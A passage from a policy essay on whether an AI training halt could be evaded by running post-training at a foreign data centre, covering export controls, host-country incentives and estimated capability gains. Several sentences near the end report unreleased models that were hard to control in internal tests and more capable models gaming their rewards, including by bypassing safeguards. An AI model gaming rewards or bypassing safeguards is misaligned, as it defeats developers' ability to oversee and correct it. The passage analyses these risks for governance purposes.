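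Even if Trump's idea became law, it might not cover post-training abroad, because it concerns companies that build data centres and the developer would rent one. A tax on the rent would also do little unless it was enormous, since the rent for the V4-Pro run is only about $5.5 million. A ban on using foreign data centres for training would work better, and it could be part of the halt. The episode still suggests that an American president might react harshly if a developer moved its training abroad.

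### What a host country gains and risks

The host country may never have to decide whether to allow the work, because data centre operators don't normally tell the government what each tenant is computing, and an order for 1,900 chips is ordinary. One operator in Singapore told reporters that training leading Chinese models there was entirely legal. An American developer's RL run would probably be legal too, unless the host has its own halt or has joined an international one.

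Once the home government complains, the host has to weigh a few million dollars in rent from one small tenant against a data centre industry that can be worth far more, and few governments would risk the industry for the rent. In the Malaysian state of Johor, operating capacity grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 900 at the end of 2025. Malaysia has approved data centre investments worth $95 billion since 2021, by Huxiu's figures. An industry of that size depends on a steady supply of American chips, which the US can restrict. In its rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system.

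ByteDance's lease in Norway provided about three-quarters of the data centre owner's revenue that year, according to Huxiu, so the owner had a strong reason not to ask awkward questions. But the Bureau threatens such companies too, with temporary export bans and a place on its Entity List, which would restrict their access to American technology. Some of Huxiu's reporting suggests that such threats work quickly. The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia that it had wanted for its next large model, and lenders froze loans to some data centre projects in the region.

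A host government would have more reason to resist pressure from the home state if it wanted its own frontier AI industry and not just rental income. It could offer the developer protection in return for a share of the company or early access to its models. It would also have a copy of the base model on its soil, which it could seize if the relationship broke down, so the developer's managers would have to trust the host more than their own government.

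Close American allies would probably refuse to host the work. Redwood Research argues that the US has been willing to pressure even friendly countries, and cites American use of sanctions to make the EU comply with US policy on Iran. China is the most obvious country that could agree, because it has its own chips and less to fear from American export rules. But an American company that took its best base model there would be responding to the halt by strengthening its government's main rival, and its managers could expect prosecution at home. China would also have to refuse if the halt were an agreement between the two countries, like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues.

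A home state without America's control over chips would have fewer ways to persuade a host. If Britain or France imposed a halt by itself, it could still punish its own companies and their managers, but it couldn't cut off a Malaysian data centre's supply of Nvidia chips. To get a host to cooperate, it would need American help or an agreement that the likely host countries had signed.

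## How much a halt loses if post-training continues abroad

Suppose the developer runs the site abroad with its base model and a few thousand chips, and no government stops the work. Governments would usually impose a halt to keep dangerous capabilities from arriving before people know how to control them, so the halt loses effectiveness to the extent that the site still makes progress towards those capabilities. The loss depends heavily on how long the halt lasts, because post-training yields most of its gains early, while the lack of new pretraining holds the developer back more as time passes.

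### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the nearest real case, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, while continuing its smaller-scale research. The company mainly wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). It would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

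Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate is that a halt of that length would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or 5% to 7% of the halt. Both can be right, because six weeks can be long enough for a company to lose its position relative to competitors even if dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time.

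The estimate is so low because researchers can keep improving their training methods, and they can use the chips that the pretraining run would have occupied. The run that starts in January should then produce a better model than a November run would have, so the company recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimate slightly understates the delay.

A waiting period works differently, by keeping each new model out of AI research for some time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that a law could begin with 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar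 work.

These delays are longer because a waiting period slows research. With a 60-day wait, researchers work with AI assistants that are 60 days out of date, which holds their work back by roughly 60 days. The next model then arrives late, so the delay grows with each generation. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small.

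### Why a state halt would differ

Lifland's figure of two or three days applies to a company that kept nearly all its researchers and chips working. A foreign site with 1,900 H100s would have about 0.2% of the computing power that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A halt that stopped all training and research at home would therefore delay progress by much more than 5% to 7% of the halt's length, even if the foreign site ran without interruption.

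Anthropic also knows roughly when it will resume, so its staff can spend the time preparing. A developer under a halt might not know when it could resume, and it would lose researchers who were unwilling to break the law. A halt would also apply to every developer in the country rather than to Anthropic alone.

The voluntary case is also too favourable in another way. Anthropic delayed pretraining to gain time for security and alignment, but a developer that goes abroad to avoid a halt may not use the time that way.

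### How much pretraining a halt now forgoes

OpenAI would have lost little progress from a year without pretraining in most years since 2022. It would lose more now, because the log-perplexity of its base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, as Cotra and Denain found.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what those capabilities will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Crossing that range would take 11 months at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the 2026 rate.

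The fast rate of progress may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once, with a lot of unused computing to draw on, in a model codenamed Spud around March 2026. If this is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up that backlog, and a later halt would forgo less. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

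Broad capability indices don't show the same sudden change. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Better prediction may therefore not yet have made finished models improve any faster.

The table below compares what a small site could do with the improvement in prediction that would be lost by halting pretraining. It assumes that 1,900 H100s run reinforcement learning (RL) continuously at 10% utilisation, with no chips set aside for experiments. The last two columns give the rise in the probability that a base model typically assigns to the correct next token.

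| Length of halt | RL at the site, in FLOP | Share of V4-Pro's pretraining | Forgone at the 2022–2025 rate | Forgone at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 6.8 × 10^23 | 7% | 0.3% | 2% |
| One year | 5.9 × 10^24 | 61% | 2% | 17% |
| Three years | 1.8 × 10^25 | 180% | 7% | 60% |

The 60% figure is an extrapolation that probably wouldn't hold. It would mean cutting log-perplexity by more than half, and nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go.

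### A halt of a few weeks

A six-week halt would end before the site had finished the V4-Pro run, which takes 60 days on 1,900 H100s. To finish in time, the developer would need about 2,700 H100s running from the first day. That is unrealistic, since the Chinese company that sent engineers to Malaysia needed more than eight weeks to prepare.

A smaller run could finish in time. With the same ratio of post-training to pretraining as DeepSeek's R1, it would take 1,900 H100s about 11 days. This could turn a new base model into a useful reasoning model, but the developer could do the same work legally at home a few weeks later, and few managers would risk prosecution for such a small head start.

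A foreign site would therefore do little to weaken a halt of a few weeks. The loss would be small in any case, because such a halt can delay progress by only a few weeks even if nobody evades it.

### A halt of about a year

A year is much more useful to the developer abroad. It has a new base model and experience post-training its earlier ones. Within a few months it could probably finish the model it was planning before the halt to release. The halt would then have failed to stop that generation of models, and the developer could spend the rest of the year improving its model.

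OpenAI's models show how much a year of post-training can add to capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI released them 11 months apart. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026).

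That year may have been exceptional, because OpenAI was using RL for reasoning on a large scale for the first time. Ivanov's comparison of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 gives a more typical rate. With equally good base models, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov concludes that capping how well base models predict text would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for closed models.

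A single site would probably gain less than 6.9 points a year. The developers in Ivanov's sample had far more chips between them, learned from each other's publications and could copy stronger models. Lambert (2026) also writes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming less accessible because it needs so many resources, and compares it to pretraining at the start of 2023.

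If the developer put the whole year's computation into one RL run, it could raise RL from 10% of V4-Pro's pretraining computation to about 60%. At the rate in Ord's graphs, this would add about 12 points to a mid-range benchmark score. Experiments would use some of the year's computation, so the gain from extra computation would be smaller, though better methods could add to the improvement.

Meanwhile, the developer would miss a year of pretraining. At the 2026 rate, that year would have improved prediction as much as OpenAI did in seven years at its earlier rate. A one-year halt could therefore lose most of its effect on the model the developer had just pretrained but still hold back later models.

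### A halt of several years

After the first year, more RL on the same model would bring smaller gains. Going from one year to three would triple the site's total RL computation, which would add about seven points at Ord's rate. The developer would also miss any methods that only work in larger training runs. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that algorithmic progress might be much slower if developers couldn't scale up training, though METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks counts against this.

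At Ivanov's rates, three years of progress without better base models would add about 21 points, compared with 40 if pretraining continued. One small site would again probably add fewer than 21.

But a developer with several years wouldn't have to limit itself to post-training. At 30% utilisation, 1,900 H100s in one well-connected cluster could repeat V4-Pro's entire pretraining in about six and a half months. By the lowest estimate Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so after one year the same chips could reach the same capability in just over two months. A frontier base model would probably need more computation than V4-Pro, but a patient developer could still train one to replace its old base model.

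Whether the developer would start pretraining abroad depends on why the site can operate. If the halt covers only pretraining, post-training abroad is legal, but pretraining there would break the law. If the halt covers both pretraining and post-training but the government can't enforce it, only the number of chips limits what the developer can do there. In that case, the longer the halt lasts, the less it matters that the developer moved only post-training at first.

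If only one country halts, AI development in other countries matters more than the site. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). After about a year, Chinese developers that were free to pretrain could match or pass anything the site produced. Lifland thinks making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, which the United States can't manage without an international agreement. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040.

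If an agreement bound every major country, a single site with only a few thousand chips could become the most advanced AI project in the world, and governments would have a strong reason to look for it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises hard questions about whether international restraint is feasible, but doesn't rule out extraordinary efforts if AI starts to transform the world. Governments willing to maintain a halt for years would probably also be willing to pressure a country that hosted such a site.

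### The model the developer starts with

These estimates describe how fast a model could improve, but the danger also depends on how capable it already is. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources say that the two companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's next internal model predicts text better than GPT-6.2, its best public model.

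A developer that took such a model abroad would have a very capable system before doing any training there. A halt on training doesn't remove existing models, so the government's first concern might be where the parameter file goes.

Slow progress also matters more when the developer starts with a strong model. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at some score on Epoch AI's index, and the developer's model is five points below it. At 13.3 points a year it would reach that score in four and a half months, and at 6.9 points a year in just under nine. If it started 20 points below, it would take 18 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one. Halving the speed of progress therefore delays the dangerous model by about four months if the gap is five points and by about 17 months if it is 20. Nobody knows what the dangerous score is, or whether one index could capture it.

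The model could also help with the research. Anthropic sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest rate of capability progress sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. A small team abroad could therefore have many AIs helping with its research.

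Those AI researchers and their experiments would have to share the site's 1,900 chips. Davidson notes that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of computing holding it back, but thinks a shortage could still slow research later. At a site with 0.2% of a frontier company's chips, that would probably happen much sooner.

### A smaller effort in a less supervised place

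Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a much weaker measure than a halt with one foreign site. Companies would train no models with lower log-perplexity for at least the next few months but could otherwise carry on. Larsen et al. think even this would be good, though less good than other ways to slow AI down. Ivanov similarly says that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing. By the same reasoning, a halt that leaves a company with a few thousand chips instead of a million is worth having, even if nobody ever closes the foreign site.

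Others argue that the remaining work would be riskier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects to limits based only on pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks they would push companies towards RL, where models may be more likely to stop behaving as their developers intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and, 凤凰网 reports, evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Mills adds that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safeguards.

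Moving abroad would make such problems harder to catch. A new site is likely to have sandbox faults like those at Kuaishou, which gave the model wrong scores. A developer hiding from its government couldn't invite outside evaluators, and it would have less protection against theft than in its own data centres.

*AI pause will likely backfire* raises a different concern, that pausing AI makes sudden jumps in capability more likely, and that these jumps cause most of the risk. After a long halt, developers could apply everything they had learned about post-training to much better base models within months. The foreign site would make that jump larger by improving post-training methods. The jump could be less surprising if the developer published its results, but a developer in hiding has little reason to publish.

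On the evidence so far, the gain in time outweighs these risks for a halt of up to about a year that starts from a model people can still control. A site with 0.2% of a frontier company's chips can do only a little of the work that the halt stops. Poor supervision is dangerous mainly if the model is already close to being able to do serious harm. The internal models that Mills describes may already be that close, so an unsupervised site could do great damage, however small.

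If a government allowed some post-training at home under inspection, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, developers that could finish their new models that way would have less reason to send them abroad. The government would give up part of the halt, but it would know what those developers were training.
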